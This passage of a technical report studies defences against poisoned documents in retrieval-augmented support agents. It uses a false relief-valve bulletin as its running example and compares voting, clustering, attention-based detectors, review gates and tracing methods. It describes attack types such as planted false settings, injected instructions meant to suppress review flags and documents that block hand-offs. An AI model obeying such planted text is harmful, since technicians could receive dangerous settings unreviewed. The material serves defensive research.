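1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know if the passage contains nothing relevant.
2. Software picks out the keywords in each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword.
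3. It discards the keywords with low counts.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages.

A keyword counts only once per answer, so a bulletin that repeats "13 bar" ten times still gets one vote. When the possible answers come from a short list, the software can skip the keywords and take a majority vote.

The table applies a majority vote to five passages retrieved for the relief valve question.

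| Retrieved passages | Votes for 10 bar | Votes for 13 bar | Don't know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four genuine passages that give the setting, one poisoned | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 bar |
| Two genuine passages that give the setting, three poisoned | 2 | 3 | 0 | 13 bar |
| One genuine passage that gives the setting, one poisoned, three on other subjects | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |

Xiang and colleagues also work out when an attacker can't change the result, whatever the poisoned passages contain. If k′ poisoned passages enter the top five, they push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones. The answer is safe if, among the genuine passages that remain:

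votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

Suppose all five genuine passages give 10 bar. One poisoned passage leaves a vote of 4 to 0, and the answer is safe because the lead of 4 is greater than the number of poisoned passages. The answer is still safe with two poisoned passages (3 to 0), but not with three (2 to 0). If only the manual's paragraph gives the setting, the vote is 1 to 0, and a single poisoned passage is enough to remove the guarantee.

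Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages per question, one of which the attacker controlled. They could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions about the news, but only 26–38% of questions with short free-form answers. With five of the ten passages poisoned, they could not guarantee any correct answers. Their passages came from Google Search, where many pages repeat the same fact, but a company's knowledge base has much less repetition.

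The keyword threshold also needs adjusting to the number of passages. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in 20% of the answers or in three of them, whichever was lower. That means two answers out of ten, but only one out of five. With five answers, both 10 and 13 would pass the threshold, and the model would choose between them from an alphabetical list that doesn't show how many answers contained each.

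#### A fault that only one bulletin covers

Voting can't distinguish a true bulletin from a false one when no other passage covers the subject. Suppose a new compressor starts showing an unfamiliar fault code, and the knowledge base has one bulletin about it. The model gets one answer from that bulletin and four replies of "I don't know", whether the bulletin is true or false. An operator who accepts a single vote will deliver the bulletin's guidance in either case, and one who requires two votes will withhold it in either case.

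Other ways of comparing passages have the same problem. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes ReliabilityRAG, which uses an entailment model to find contradictions between passages and keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other. If the manual and the false bulletin contradict each other and nothing else mentions the setting, the software can build an equally large set around either one. If only the bulletin mentions the setting, there is no contradiction to find.

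New faults are also the questions for which technicians most need a support agent, since few people have seen the fault before.

### Clustering and the model's own memory

Attackers often generate several poisoned texts in the same way, which makes the texts unusually similar. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to filter retrieved passages. It first sorts the passages into two groups by their embeddings and discards a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also checks how many words the passages share, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a poisoned one.

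A single poisoned passage has no near-copies, so the first stage leaves it for the second by design. In the second stage, the model writes down relevant information from its training, compares it with the retrieved passages, and discards material that conflicts or looks malicious. It then selects either its own information or the passages as the basis for its answer.

Clustering could also backfire if a company has added several correct entries for each dangerous setting, because near-identical genuine entries may look much like an attack.

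AstuteRAG relies even more on the model's memory. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model first writes its own passages about the question without seeing any documents. It then labels each passage as remembered or retrieved, groups those that agree, and removes unreliable ones, repeating this step several times if necessary. It then writes one answer per group and picks the most reliable, based partly on how many sources agree and partly on its own confidence. *Astute RAG* (2024) presents the method as a remedy for poor retrieval in general, where a model's memory can often correct a bad passage.

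The model may remember nothing useful about the relief valve. It could then write a passage with a plausible guess, and if that guess were 13 bar, the passage would look like independent support for the bulletin. The last step also uses the kind of confidence signal that false evidence tends to raise.

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, using PoisonedRAG texts. The lowest poisoning rate in the table, 20%, means one planted text. Each cell for a poisoned knowledge base gives accuracy, then attack success.

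| Method | No poisoning, accuracy | 20% poisoned | 60% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71% | 26%, 73% | 3%, 97% |
| RobustRAG | 61% | 51%, 27% | 23%, 63% |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 58%, 37% | 40%, 56% |
| AstuteRAG | 75% | 77%, 11% | 68%, 19% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 65% | 43%, 50% | 56%, 3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 82% | 82%, 9% | 84%, 1% |

As in the voting example, RobustRAG does fairly well against one planted text and badly once poisoned texts are in the majority. With TrustRAG, attacks using a single text still succeeded 50% of the time after clustering. Its second stage cut that to 9%, but that stage depends heavily on what the model learned in training, and Llama 3.1 8B could answer 70% of these questions without any documents. A company should expect much less from TrustRAG and AstuteRAG on questions that its model can't answer without retrieval.

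The checks also take time. Zhou and colleagues found that AstuteRAG and TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG, and RobustRAG about 12 times as long. Xiang and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1.2 to 3.7 times for RobustRAG, which can generate its separate answers in parallel.

### Sceptical prompts

The easiest defence to add is an instruction telling the model to examine its sources before answering. Researchers often use InstructRAG to represent this approach, but in the original *InstructRAG* (2024), a model writes explanations of how the correct answer follows from a set of retrieved documents, some of them unhelpful. These explanations serve as worked examples in the prompt or as training data. The method beat the best competing one by an average of 8.3% across five question sets, but these tests involved irrelevant passages, not an attacker. Zhurekbay and colleagues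 describe the InstructRAG they tested only as sceptical instructions added to the prompt, so results reported under that name may not all be for the same defence.

Scepticism helps most when the model has a reason to doubt a passage, such as a conflict between the bulletin and the manual. The model may detect that conflict, much as brief reasoning helped models detect false results in the tests by Li and colleagues. Scepticism can't replace a missing manual, and a prompt that makes the model doubt every unsupported claim would also make it doubt a genuine bulletin about a new fault.

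### Looking for signs of poisoning

Some filters look for features that poisoned passages tend to have, which doesn't require a second source on the same subject. FilterRAG, which Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed against PoisonedRAG, uses a small language model to draft an answer from each passage. It then measures how densely the passage is packed with words from the question and that answer:

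density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

The software discards passages above a set density. PoisonedRAG's texts score high because they repeat the question and state the answer directly. But a good service bulletin is also dense, since it names the part and gives the setting with little else, so a strict threshold could remove the clearest genuine documentation. Xu and colleagues object more broadly that many defences assume poisoned text looks abnormal, while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits in with the rest of the collection.

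#### The policy-aware defence

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, July 2026) reported a filter that made no mistakes in testing. The test used a military simulation in which a language model directed drones and ground vehicles using 60 written rules, divided equally among workflow, rules of engagement and equipment capabilities. Without a defence, one planted rule reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands.

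The defence has two detectors. One learns a boundary around the embeddings of the genuine rules and flags anything outside it. The other measures how far a rule is from its nearest neighbour in each category:

spread = largest of the three distances − smallest

For example, a genuine workflow rule might have distances of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.35, a spread of 0.30. The planted rules mixed vocabulary from all three categories to match as many commands as possible. One might have distances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.28, a spread of 0.08. The detector flags any rule with a spread below 0.17.

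Together the detectors caught all 24 planted rules, raised no false alarms and added about 7 milliseconds per command. The system also retrieves ten candidates to fill three places, which is sensible for any filter because removing a bad rule then doesn't leave the model short of material.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform against a more careful attacker. Solanki and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the gap between the genuine rules and the planted ones, and every planted rule mixed the categories. They leave attacks written for a single category to future work. The false bulletin is that kind of attack because it concerns only a relief valve. Its embedding would be almost the same if it gave the correct pressure. Their system also permanently deletes whatever it flags, which would be dangerous if it flagged a genuine correction.

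#### The model's attention

Ren and colleagues look at the answering model instead of the text. As a language model writes each token, it calculates attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier token. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the answer's attention to each retrieved document and divides by the document's length. It then scales the results to add up to 1 and calculates their entropy H, using the formula that semantic entropy applies to groups of answers.

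The entropy H is 1.61 if five documents get equal shares, but 0.78 if one gets 80% and the others get 5% each. Ren and colleagues found that answers based on poisoned passages tended to have lower entropy because the model concentrated on those passages. They trained a simple classifier on entropy and related measures.

They tested it on three sets of questions that require facts from several articles, again replacing two of the five passages with PoisonedRAG texts in half the cases. The table gives the AUROC.

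| Question set | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MuSiQue | 0.88 | 0.91 |

D-SCAN also detected poisoned passages when the attack failed to change the answer, which would warn an operator before harm occurred. But Qwen2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, scored 0.79 to 0.85 as a detector without special training, so measuring attention in a single answer had only a modest advantage.

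The test questions probably favour the detector, because a model that has to combine facts from several articles will naturally spread its attention. The relief valve question has its whole answer in one paragraph, so a model reading only genuine text should concentrate on that paragraph too. D-SCAN might then flag many correct answers, and Ren and colleagues didn't test questions of this kind. The operator also needs the attention weights, which companies that sell models through an online service don't normally provide.

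### How the defences compare

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences against single poisoned documents, using six of the eight models from their main experiment. Four of the defences are already described above, and the fifth rewords the user's question before retrieval. The table shows attack success averaged over the six models and three question sets.

| Kind of attack | No defence | Reworded question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
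|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 53% | 49% | 30% | 50% | 19% | 31% |
| Invented authority | 67% | 64% | 40% | 44% | 19% | 40% |
| Supposed update | 74% | 71% | 42% | 61% | 20% | 39% |
| Denial | 76% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 18% | 47% |
| Direct instruction | 74% | 73% | 30% | 64% | 19% | 26% |

RobustRAG reduces every attack to about the same success rate, probably because a claim that the manual is out of date can't influence an answer that the model writes from the manual's paragraph alone. RobustRAG protects less well when the answer requires combining facts from several passages, as diagnosing a compressor fault often does. DenialRAG still succeeded 31% of the time on HotpotQA, which has questions of this kind, compared with 14% on Natural Questions and 10% on MS-MARCO.

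How well the other defences work depends much more on the model. With AstuteRAG, the five attacks succeeded 6–9% of the time on GPT-5.2 but 42–65% on GPT-5-mini. InstructRAG cut DenialRAG's success rate from 74% to 20% on GPT-5-mini, but only from 90% to 87% on Mistral-7B. A company can't assume that a defence will work as well after it switches to a cheaper model.

Zhurekbay and colleagues report only attack success for the defended systems, so their results don't show how many of the remaining answers were correct and how many were refusals.

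Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy in RAG Security Bench, which covers seven defences. In their test on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, almost all of the retrieved texts were poisoned, a much heavier attack than a single poisoned document.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG: correct | PoisonedRAG: attack success | CorruptRAG-AK: correct | CorruptRAG-AK: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
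| None | 27% | 62% | 4% | 88% |
| Reworded question | 25% | 62% | 4% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 27% | 60% | 4% | 89% |
| Embedding norm filter | 27% | 61% | 4% | 89% |
| InstructRAG | 39% | 57% | 37% | 62% |
| AstuteRAG | 39% | 58% | 23% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 31% | 46% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 5% | 70% | 4% |

The two simple filters had almost no effect. Perplexity filtering failed because poisoned text written by a language model reads as smoothly as genuine text. Zhou and colleagues also found heavy overlap between the two.

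TrustRAG did far better here than in the other comparison, partly because its clustering stage can detect several similar poisoned texts but not a single one. The number of texts can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhou and colleagues reported that attacks with a single text succeeded only 9% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, while Zhurekbay and colleagues found 47%. The second figure is close to the 50% for clustering alone, so the two groups may have run different versions of the defence.

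TrustRAG's 68–70% accuracy is also less reassuring than it looks. The retrieved passages contained almost no genuine text, so most of the correct answers must have come from what the model learned in training.

### Separating instructions from data

The defences above are mainly meant to stop the model from using false content, while others are meant to stop it from obeying commands in retrieved text. A company can put the passages between markers and remind the model that everything inside them is reference material. Xu and colleagues list both methods among the defences that the BIPIA benchmark evaluates. Model developers can also train the model on examples in which a document contains a command and the correct response ignores it.

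This can be valuable against the part of the bulletin meant to suppress the confidence flag. In the earlier example, perfect separation would cut unreviewed wrong answers per 100 technicians from 25 to 5 with a good gate, and from 40 to 34 with a poor one.

Keeping instructions and data perfectly separate wouldn't reduce how often a model repeats the false 13 bar pressure setting, because the setting is data. The model would ignore the instruction to suppress confidence flags but still use the setting, as it would one from a genuine bulletin.

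### What a test has to report

Attack success alone can be misleading, because a defence can lower it by refusing to answer. Zhou and colleagues warn about this, and it happened in the UK building standards study. A test should therefore sort every answer into one of four groups:

correct + attacker's answer + other wrong answer + refusal = 100%

A technician can phone an engineer after a refusal but may act on a wrong answer. When RAG Security Bench tested RobustRAG against the CorruptRAG-AK attack, 46% of answers were correct and 26% were the ones the attacker wanted. At least 28% were neither, and the two published rates don't show how many of those were refusals.

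The same four figures are needed for a clean knowledge base, because the defence will run on every question and most questions will have nothing to do with an attack. One failed attack in the benchmark gives an idea of how defences affect answers in that case. The Phantom attack is designed to make a system refuse questions that contain a trigger word, but on Natural Questions its text never reached the retrieved passages, so the system was effectively working with clean material. The system answered 99% of the questions correctly without a defence, 98% with InstructRAG, 95% with AstuteRAG, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. With RobustRAG, it refused 14% of the questions.

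Xu and colleagues add that a report should state what the attacker knows, how many documents the attacker can plant, and how much the defence slows the system down. They found that researchers had tested few defences against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. RobustRAG is one exception because its guarantee covers any text the attacker might write.

In tests of a defence for a support agent, the choice of questions matters as much as the measurements. An operator should include questions about settings that the model gets wrong without retrieval, and some about settings that appear in only one document. Otherwise a defence may score well because the model can answer from memory or because several documents repeat the answer, advantages the agent won't have when a technician asks about the relief valve.

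## Deciding on human review without trusting the retrieved text

The review gate can still stop a false bulletin that gets past every filter, but only if the bulletin can't influence the gate. No text from the knowledge base should therefore be able to lower the chance that a person reviews the answer, though it may raise that chance. For example, if a manual warns that only certified engineers may adjust a valve, holding the answer for review only delays it briefly.

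A gate that relies on confidence alone breaks the principle, because false content and embedded injections can both push the score up. The remedy is to add conditions that the text of a document can't affect:

hold = F(question, document records, chance) or c < t

An answer is held for human review if a set of fixed rules, F, requires it or if the confidence score c is below the threshold t. A high c therefore can't cancel a hold that F has made. A poisoned document can still make a wrong answer pass the confidence test, but the chance of review can't fall below the level that F guarantees. That level has to be high for any answer that could injure someone.

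Security engineers call this kind of restriction information-flow control. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) applies it to the final answer. The model that writes the answer receives the question and a list of certified claims, and must use only those claims. A review gate can be stricter because it doesn't need to read the documents.

### Rules that a document can't switch off

Ordinary code should set the flag for human review. The code can hold an answer when the model requests review, but it should never deliver an answer because the model didn't request review.

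The most important rule is that the gate holds every question about pressure, electricity or disabling a safety device for human review, whatever the confidence score. A keyword list is the easiest way to detect these questions, but it would miss a technician's message that "the thing on top of the tank keeps hissing". A small classifier would catch more of these messages. It should take only the technician's messages as input, because the agent's earlier replies may repeat text from a poisoned document.

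A harmless-sounding question can also lead to a dangerous answer. If a technician asks why the compressor keeps cutting out, the agent might suggest raising the relief valve setting. The code should check the draft answer for dangerous subjects as well as the question. A poisoned document could influence the draft's wording in a way that lets it pass this second check, but it can't undo a hold based on the question.

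Another rule holds an answer for human review if it depends on a single new or unconfirmed document. The code should take the document's age and approval from the provenance log, since an attacker can write any date or signature in the text. Identifying which document an answer depends on is harder, because the document can also influence the model's citations. The safest version holds the answer if the model received any chunk from a new or unconfirmed document, but this would hold many harmless answers in a knowledge base that changes daily. The software could instead generate a second answer from confirmed documents alone and compare the values. If the first answer gives 13 bar and the second gives 10, the first depended on the bulletin.

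Requiring two sources for every answer would have the same weaknesses as voting between passages, because an attacker can plant two documents and a correct setting may appear in only one legitimate document.

Random audits cover mistakes that the other rules don't anticipate. If the agent gives 34 wrong answers, reviewing a random 2% of all answers has a 50% chance of finding at least one of them, and reviewing 5% has an 83% chance. Audits won't protect most of the technicians who receive those answers, but finding one wrong answer can lead the company to the poisoned document.

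The confidence score can also come from a scorer that never reads the retrieved text, such as Pinocchio, so an injection in the bulletin can't target the scorer directly. But the scorer still reads the answer, which contains the bulletin's 13 bar figure. It can therefore be used in the confidence test but can't replace the fixed rules.

### A short example in code

This pseudocode combines the rules. The thresholds are invented.

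```
function send(question, answer, chunks, confidence):
    reasons = empty list

    if safety_subject(question) or safety_subject(answer):
        add "safety subject" to reasons

    for each chunk in chunks:
        record = provenance_log[chunk.document_id]
        if record is missing, unconfirmed or under 30 days old:
            add "new or unconfirmed source" to reasons

    if random_number() < 0.02:
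        add "audit" to reasons

    if confidence is missing or confidence < 0.8:
        add "low confidence" to reasons

    if reasons is empty:
        deliver answer
    else:
        hold answer for an engineer, with reasons
```

The table runs several versions of the compressor case through the code, leaving out the 2% chance of an audit.

| Case | Confidence | Reasons to hold | A gate using confidence alone |
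|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the relief valve setting, false bulletin six days old | 0.93 | Safety subject, new source | Delivers 13 bar |
| The same, with an injection that raises the score | 0.99 | Safety subject, new source | Delivers 13 bar |
| The same question, false bulletin approved by mistake a year ago | 0.93 | Safety subject | Delivers 13 bar |
| Question about the compressor cutting out, year-old bulletin, answer suggests raising the valve setting | 0.90 | Safety subject, from the answer | Delivers the suggestion |
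| Question about the warranty, old and confirmed documents | 0.95 | None | Delivers the answer |
| Question about the warranty, no relevant document | 0.60 | Low confidence | Holds the answer |

The fourth case is the weakest, because the hold depends on the wording of an answer that the bulletin helped to shape.

As with urgent bulletins, someone could upload fake documents to swamp the engineers with answers held for review. Technicians may also learn which words cause a delay and start avoiding them. Quick reviews are probably the best protection against that.

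### Where the check should sit

In the pseudocode, the function that sends the answer also runs the check, so the agent can't reach the technician without going through it. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, show why this placement matters. Their simulated bank agent had to verify a customer's identity before changing anything in the bank's records. They compared an agent without a gate to two designs that enforced this rule in code.

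| Design | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Check tied to the stage of the conversation | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Check on the tool call itself | 0% | 49.0% |

The stage-based gate failed because the software had to infer which stage the conversation had reached, and when it inferred wrongly, the agent could make a change before verifying the customer. The other gate intercepted every tool call that would change something, and none of the 467 calls went through before verification. Written instructions helped less reliably. They cut the share of tasks with an unauthorised change from 41.7% to 15.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for models that already followed the rule.

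This comparison of gates used one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which received all the right documents and no poisoned ones. Identity verification is also easier to enforce than a subject rule, because the software records whether it has happened. A gate for safety questions should never block a transfer to a person, but the study's gate presumably would until the customer proved their identity, because the study also classes a transfer as a change.

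### How existing support agents route cases

Many support agents decide whether to hand off to a human partly from what the customer writes, which a retrieved document can't change directly. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in production that splits this decision between models and code. One model reads the customer's message and the conversation so far, and chooses a route before the system retrieves anything. Later, a model chooses whether to answer, ask for more information or hand off. Python code enforces the hand-off rules and limits how often the agent can ask for clarification.

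A poisoned document could lead the later model not to hand over a case, but it couldn't cancel a hand-off that the code had already made. The conversation history is a possible weak point because it includes earlier answers based on retrieved documents. After launch, reviewers rated the system 89.5% accurate, compared with 79.0% for an older one that used only retrieval. Wu and colleagues don't claim to have fully tested how the new system chooses between answering and handing over.

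*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built at the bank NatWest, that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate model detects customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable and directs them to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. In tests, its precision (the share of its hand-offs that were needed) and recall (the share of needed hand-offs that it made) were both above 90%. That is good for a bank's first point of contact, but a model with 90% recall would miss one dangerous question in ten.

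Alibaba's support agent has two monitoring algorithms, one that detects signs of frustration and one that detects when a customer's request has moved beyond what the agent can handle. Human supervisors can also take over at any time. None of these is likely to catch the false valve setting, because a technician who gets a clear answer of 13 bar has no reason to be frustrated or change the subject.

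#### Hand-off rules in the knowledge base

Some designs let documents determine when an agent transfers a customer to a person. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around a fictional bank with 698 documents. Under its system prompt, the agent should transfer customers only as a last resort and only with their agreement. If the agent can handle the issue but the customer still wants a person, the agent may transfer them after the fourth request. The prompt also lets guidance in the knowledge base override both rules.

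Anyone able to add documents to such a knowledge base could therefore try to stop transfers by adding one that looks like an ordinary internal policy. The text wouldn't need to be disguised as a system command, because the real system prompt already gives documents authority over transfers. Shi and colleagues didn't test poisoned policies, so their benchmark doesn't show how often agents would obey one.

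Letting retrieved documents decide when to hand a case to a person is convenient because staff can change a policy without touching the software. A company can keep most of that convenience by letting documents add reasons for a hand-off but not remove any. The rules for dangerous subjects should be in code or in a settings file that the people who upload documents can't edit.

A company can also check its logs for hand-offs that should have happened. *SCOPE* (2026) turns written policies into narrow questions, which a model answers, and code that combines the answers. In a customer-service example, the model answers one question about whether the case called for a hand-off and another about whether the agent's last reply made one. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count as a hand-off. The model answers the first question from the whole conversation, including the agent's replies,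 so a company worried about poisoning should also run that question on the customer's messages alone.

### The cost of each gate

Suppose the compressor agent answers 10,000 questions a month, 500 of them about dangerous subjects. It makes 20 ordinary mistakes on those 500 and 380 on the rest. The false bulletin adds 45 wrong answers about the relief valve.

The confidence gate uses a threshold of 0.8 and the error rates Li and colleagues found for Jev 1.13. It holds 88% of ordinary mistakes, 24% of mistakes caused by the bulletin and 9% of correct answers. The subject gate recognises 95% of dangerous questions and wrongly holds 1% of the others. Each review takes ten minutes, and for now the engineers catch every mistake they review. Apart from Jev's rates, all these numbers are invented.

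| Gate | Reviews | Reviewer hours | Dangerous wrong answers caught, of 65 | Other wrong answers caught, of 380 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1,223 | 204 | 28 | 334 |
| Subject | 570 | 95 | 62 | 4 |
| Both | 1,717 | 286 | 63 | 335 |

The subject gate catches more than twice as many dangerous answers as the confidence gate, with less than half the review time. Reviewers spend about an hour and a half for each dangerous answer caught, compared with seven hours under the confidence gate.

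But the confidence gate is much better at catching ordinary mistakes. It finds one wrong answer of any kind for every 34 minutes of review, while the subject gate takes almost an hour and a half. It also works on subjects that nobody thought to put on a list. A wrong answer about a warranty won't injure anyone, but hundreds of them a month would lose the company money and customers.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, make a similar case for content moderation, where people can't read everything. They trained a scorer on signals such as token probabilities and stated confidence, then chose the threshold with the lowest combined cost of reviews and missed errors. Their method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing measures of uncertainty. In their main setting, a review cost about 64% as much as a missed error. A wrong relief valve setting costs far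 more than a review, so the company shouldn't let a score decide whether a person checks it.

If the knowledge base contained no poisoned document, the confidence gate would catch about 18 of the 20 dangerous mistakes and the subject gate 19. A company that compared them only on clean documents could easily conclude that it didn't need the subject gate.

### Human intervention at Alibaba

The table assumes perfect reviewers. A field experiment at Alibaba gives some idea of how people perform when they take over from an AI agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer-service workers on the company's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 to supervise an AI agent on standard enquiries, alongside their other chats. The rest handled every chat themselves.

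Customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale for enquiries that the AI agent could handle. The share of customers who contacted the company again about the same problem didn't change significantly. The next table compares each type of AI chat with similar chats that people handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
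| Algorithm detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | None detected | None detected |
| Algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | None detected | −0.86 |

Workers dealt well with requests that were too difficult for the agent. These chats took longer than all-human ones, but customers were just as satisfied. Workers did much worse when customers were already frustrated. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 for technical problems, and took less initiative to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats were beyond saving, and that stepping in earlier would help.

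This supports holding a dangerous answer for review before the technician sees it, instead of waiting for a complaint, but the evidence is indirect. The comparison between types of takeover relies on matching similar chats because the types weren't assigned at random. The workers were also solving customers' problems, not checking a technical value. They followed the same standard procedures as the AI agent, so an error in a procedure could have reached the customer whether a worker or the agent was answering.

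### How stated certainty affects people

A confident draft can make its reader more confident too. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference is small, but in a randomised experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people's confidence in their own judgement followed the AI's stated confidence, and the effect continued after the AI was no longer involved.

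Showing a confidence score doesn't necessarily help people find errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews experiments in which high scores made people more likely to accept a recommendation without improving their decisions. Hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but didn't improve their accuracy. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites more encouraging studies, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" led people to check more and rely less on wrong answers.

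These findings can both be true. Hedging may make people suspicious of right and wrong answers alike, so it helps only if it appears mainly on the wrong ones. Ren and colleagues found that poisoned text tends to make a model more confident and consistent, so the reviewer may see the fewest warnings on poisoned answers, where they are most needed.

More detailed warnings can also backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people difficult medical questions and showed them fixed AI answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the provided links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. In the compressor example, a display could do more harm than good if it discouraged an engineer from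 opening the design file.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested people as a backup for GPT-5-mini, using more than 420 participants from an online panel. Sending them the model's low-confidence questions raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions.

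The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people accepted correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Engineers checking a valve they know should do better than members of the public taking a hard test, but only if they have something reliable to check the AI's answer against.

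### What the reviewer should see

The obvious design for a review screen shows the draft answer beside the passage it cites. If the answer is poisoned, that passage is the false bulletin, so the reviewer will see 13 bar in both and could wrongly approve the answer. The same error occurred with an automated answer checker in the UK building standards study. Without the manifest filter, the checker passed 115 wrong answers, 110 of which cited a planted passage.

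A human reviewer who makes the same comparison can undo most of the subject gate's benefit. In the cost example, the gate holds about 43 of the 45 wrong answers caused by the bulletin. If reviewers approve four in five of those 43, 34 go out along with the two that the gate missed, for a total of 36. This is slightly worse than the 34 that the confidence gate would let through with perfect reviewers.

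A better screen first shows the technician's question and the compressor's model number but hides the draft. The engineer looks up the setting in the design file, outside the knowledge base, and enters it. The software then shows the draft and marks any difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives some support for this order. For each extra point of confidence people had in their initial answer, their odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation fell by about 42%. That helps when the engineer is right, but an engineer who confidently remembers an old setting could reject a correction, so the rule has to require looking the value up instead of relying on memory.

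After the engineer enters a value, the screen can show why the gate held the answer, who uploaded each source and when, and any passages that disagree. The model's confidence score and explanation are better left out. In the same experiment, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

Breaking the review into smaller questions may also help. When Xu and colleagues split problems into parts and asked people about the parts where the model was unsure, accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts but didn't improve on detecting deception. An engineer could therefore answer "What is this tank's maximum pressure?" more reliably than they could judge whether a bulletin looks suspicious.

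The company can measure its reviewers' error rate by occasionally adding drafts with known mistakes to the queue, while keeping those drafts from reaching technicians. Some should cite a convincing false source, since those are the hardest to catch. If the design file has no entry for a valve, the reviewer has nothing to compare the draft with either. The agent should then tell the technician to leave the setting alone until the engineer responsible for the valve confirms it.

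## Tracing and removing a poisoned document

When a false answer gets past the review gate, the log does not mark it as wrong, and the valve may cause no trouble for months. The company will probably find out about the error from something other than the confidence flag.

### Warning signs outside the review gate

*TracLLM* (2025), a paper on finding the text that led to a model's output, lists four ways to discover a wrong answer: user reports, fact-checking software, attack detectors and the developers' own tests.

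User reports tend to come late. Suppose one in 50 technicians who receive the 13 bar answer notices that it conflicts with the valve's nameplate and reports it. On average, 50 technicians will have received the answer by the first report. A field failure may take even longer, and investigators could easily blame the valve or the technician. They are more likely to suspect the agent if service records include the source of each setting.

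Fixed test questions can work much faster. Engineers write questions about the most dangerous settings and take the correct answers from the design files. Software then puts the questions to the agent every night and compares the values. At the earlier rates for retrieval and belief, the bulletin changes 45% of answers about the valve. If the software asks about the valve three times a night, the chance of at least one wrong answer on the first night is:

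1 − 0.55³ = 0.83

After two nights the probability is 97%. This holds only if the attempts are independent, so the three questions should be worded differently in case one wording never retrieves the bulletin. Genuine revisions will also change some answers, so each alert should list any documents that were not retrieved before.

Another sign of poisoning is a new document that dominates retrieval. A count across all questions would hide the bulletin, which appears only for questions about one valve. If the software counts by subject, a document that goes from being retrieved for 0% of relief valve questions to 90% in a week will stand out. A genuine bulletin would do the same, so an engineer should reread the document.

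#### Detection without a report

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a detector that runs before the model answers. It measures how strongly each word in the retrieved documents affects the model's readiness to begin an answer. If the same influential words appear in several documents, TRACE tests them again and then raises an alarm. These words often include the attacker's answer, so an investigator would know what to look for.

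At its most sensitive setting, TRACE caught over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all six models tested. A more balanced setting caught about 88% on three models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. Like D-SCAN, TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations.

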